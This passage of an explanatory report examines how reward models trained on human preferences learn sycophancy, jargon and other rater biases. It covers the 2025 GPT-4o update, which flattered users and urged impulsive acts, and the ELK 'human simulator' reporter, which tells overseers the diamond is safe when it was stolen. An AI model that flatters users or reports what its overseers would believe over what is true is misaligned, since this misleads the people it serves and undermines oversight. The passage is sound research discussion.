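| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement also comes from cases where the user was right. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. If users are usually right, "agree with the user" is a much simpler rule that works as a shortcut for "say what is true".

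Current reward models seem to have learned to favor agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice questions that each could answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. They then tried removing the direction in each network's internal activity that corresponded to agreement, a method that had worked for length. It could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

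*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the average scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and the agreeing answers scored higher for a substantial share of prompts. Replacing the human raters does not remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model used a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy to choose between answers, but a reward model fitted to its choices still rewarded sycophancy.

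### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Features of ordinary answers occur together, so a correlation can't show which one raters like. An expert's answer, for example, may contain both jargon and better information. To separate the features, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

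The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The choices matched most often for lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'.

Some of these preferences were already in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, so knowing which answer contained it reduces uncertainty about the rater's choice by less than 0.01 bits per comparison. The reward models, which strongly favour jargon, therefore exaggerate a slight preference in the data. Even that preference may not be for jargon itself, since people no longer favoured it when the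 answers differed little in other ways.

Expressions of doubt can lower the scores that reward models give to correct answers. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models, so a developer could mistake a familiar style for quality.

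All these experiments test for habits that somebody already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for habits automatically in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using a network that splits each answer into features that people can describe. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten such features accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can expose raters' biases.

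Movva and colleagues found, among other habits, that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, often in favour of toxic ones. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, overruling the users' choices, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how far to trust its users' choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on April 24 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

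The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the button signal, so we can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

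OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The buttons and the trial both measured whether users liked the model in the short term, so they were not independent checks. A bias towards pleasing answers would raise both scores. The testers instead judged the model by how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

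### Predicting the raters, mistakes included

Some of these failures would disappear if reward models predicted people better. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment didn't share the reward models' preference for jargon, so a more accurate model wouldn't have it. But a more accurate model would also copy the raters' own mistakes more closely.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth argues from the premise that any data about what people want is at best a proxy for what they value. A network that has already learned a lot about the world may contain a simple representation of human values. If it then trains on ratings, it could predict them well by using that representation. But the ratings come from the rating process, including its errors, so a good enough predictor will do better still by modelling that process directly.

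The hopeful outcome therefore requires data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the ratings were produced. Wentworth calls this a window and says it may not exist. He gave this path a 10% to 20% chance of producing an AI with the right values, assuming the network contains a simple representation of them.

Marty and colleagues' description-length formula shows what such a window could look like, with invented figures.

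| Way of predicting ratings | Bits to state | Excess bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 20 | 0.10 |
| Use the representation of human values | 100 | 0.05 |
| Model the raters, mistakes included | 5,100 | 0 |

An ideal compressor would use length for up to 1,600 comparisons, human values from 1,600 to 100,000, and the model of the raters after that. Beyond 100,000 comparisons, more data of the same kind would therefore make the result worse. But a network trained on a lot of text about how people judge things might need only 150 bits to use a model of the raters. The best choice would then change from length to that model at 1,300 comparisons, and would never be human values.

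In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar problem for a system that answers factual questions. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers want a second part of the system, the reporter, to say whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on answers from people who have watched the video.

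The reporter could learn to translate what the AI has inferred about the diamond into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. Or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe, which they call human simulation. If people label every training case correctly, both kinds of reporter give the same answers and have the same loss. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

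Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator, because it can predict them. If people get 1% of 10,000 yes-or-no answers wrong, a direct translator needs about 800 extra bits to account for those errors. A simulator that predicts every error needs none, so an ideal compressor would choose it unless describing the simulator took over 800 bits more than describing the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for discouraging simulation, such as rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A simulator could still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among accounts of events that fit the video.

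### Error or value?

Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and neither does the correct answer in some preference data. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is wrong even if every rater prefers it, and the workers in Sharma and colleagues' study who chose a false answer were presumably trying to choose a true one. But there is no correct answer to how long or how friendly a response should be, so it is less clear what would count as a mistake.

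One view is that people value whatever they choose. This keeps researchers from replacing the raters' taste with their own, and it makes error easy to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a standard of this kind when they count a reward model's disagreement with the human majority as an error. By this standard, training the reward models on extra examples meant to discourage flattery made them worse. Their disagreement with people about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because even before the training they chose flattering answers less often than people did.

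A more serious difficulty is that people's choices depend on how they are asked. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preferred answers in Chatbot Arena were usually more agreeable than the rejected ones, while in Community Alignment they were slightly less agreeable. The two datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, and a developer cannot decide which to use from the view that values are choices.

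Another view is that the standard should be what raters would choose if they knew the facts and had time to think. On this view, the workers who believed a false answer made a mistake, and so did anyone who chose a long answer because they assumed it must be thorough. OpenAI seems to have had something similar in mind when it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

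Considered judgments are harder to collect and may concern different things. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in people's reasons for choosing particular answers (from the HelpSteer2 dataset) and in what people wrote about how AI should behave in general (from the PRISM dataset).

| Theme | Reasons for particular choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
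| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people wrote the two sets of comments, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind on reflection. Someone choosing between two explanations of a tax form also has little reason to mention fairness. But the gap means a developer can't assume that general statements and particular choices will lead to the same reward model.

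Reflection may not be enough. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue from humanity's moral record that an AI built to share people's preferences might as easily cause a catastrophe as avert one. They also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them. They concede that it is not obvious what to use instead.

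Both views become more complicated when people disagree. Suppose 100 raters each make 20 choices between a long answer and a short one, and 60% of all the choices are for the long answer. Every rater might lean slightly towards long answers, or 60 raters might always choose them and 40 never. A Bradley-Terry model with a single score for each answer type gives long answers the same lead of 0.41 in both cases, and a code based on it needs about 1,940 bits to record the choices. The cases are easy to tell apart if the data record who made each choice. When raters have fixed tastes, one bit per rater is enough, or 100 bits in all, but knowing who chose saves nothing when all raters have the same slight preference.

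Datasets that identify their raters make this comparison possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that PRISM makes it possible to study differences between raters, which other datasets treat as noise. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described their values before they rated any answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) adds that the models were told to keep each answer under 50 words, partly to limit the influence of length. On the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues predicted choices better when they gave each rater separate weights for subjective features, so at least some of the disagreement is stable. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement on GPT-4o that a single default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week.

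A rater who consistently differs from others may have different values, or may just pick the first answer every time out of laziness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree will not reveal the problem. For example, if everyone is rushing to finish a batch, they may all choose the answer that looks more thorough.

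Developers can sometimes tell whether a rater chose a long answer by mistake by asking her again under better conditions. They could show her the long answer she chose over a shorter one and point out that its second half repeats the first. If she switches to the short answer, her first choice was a mistake by her own standards. If she keeps the long one because the repetition helps her remember, her choice reflects something she wants.
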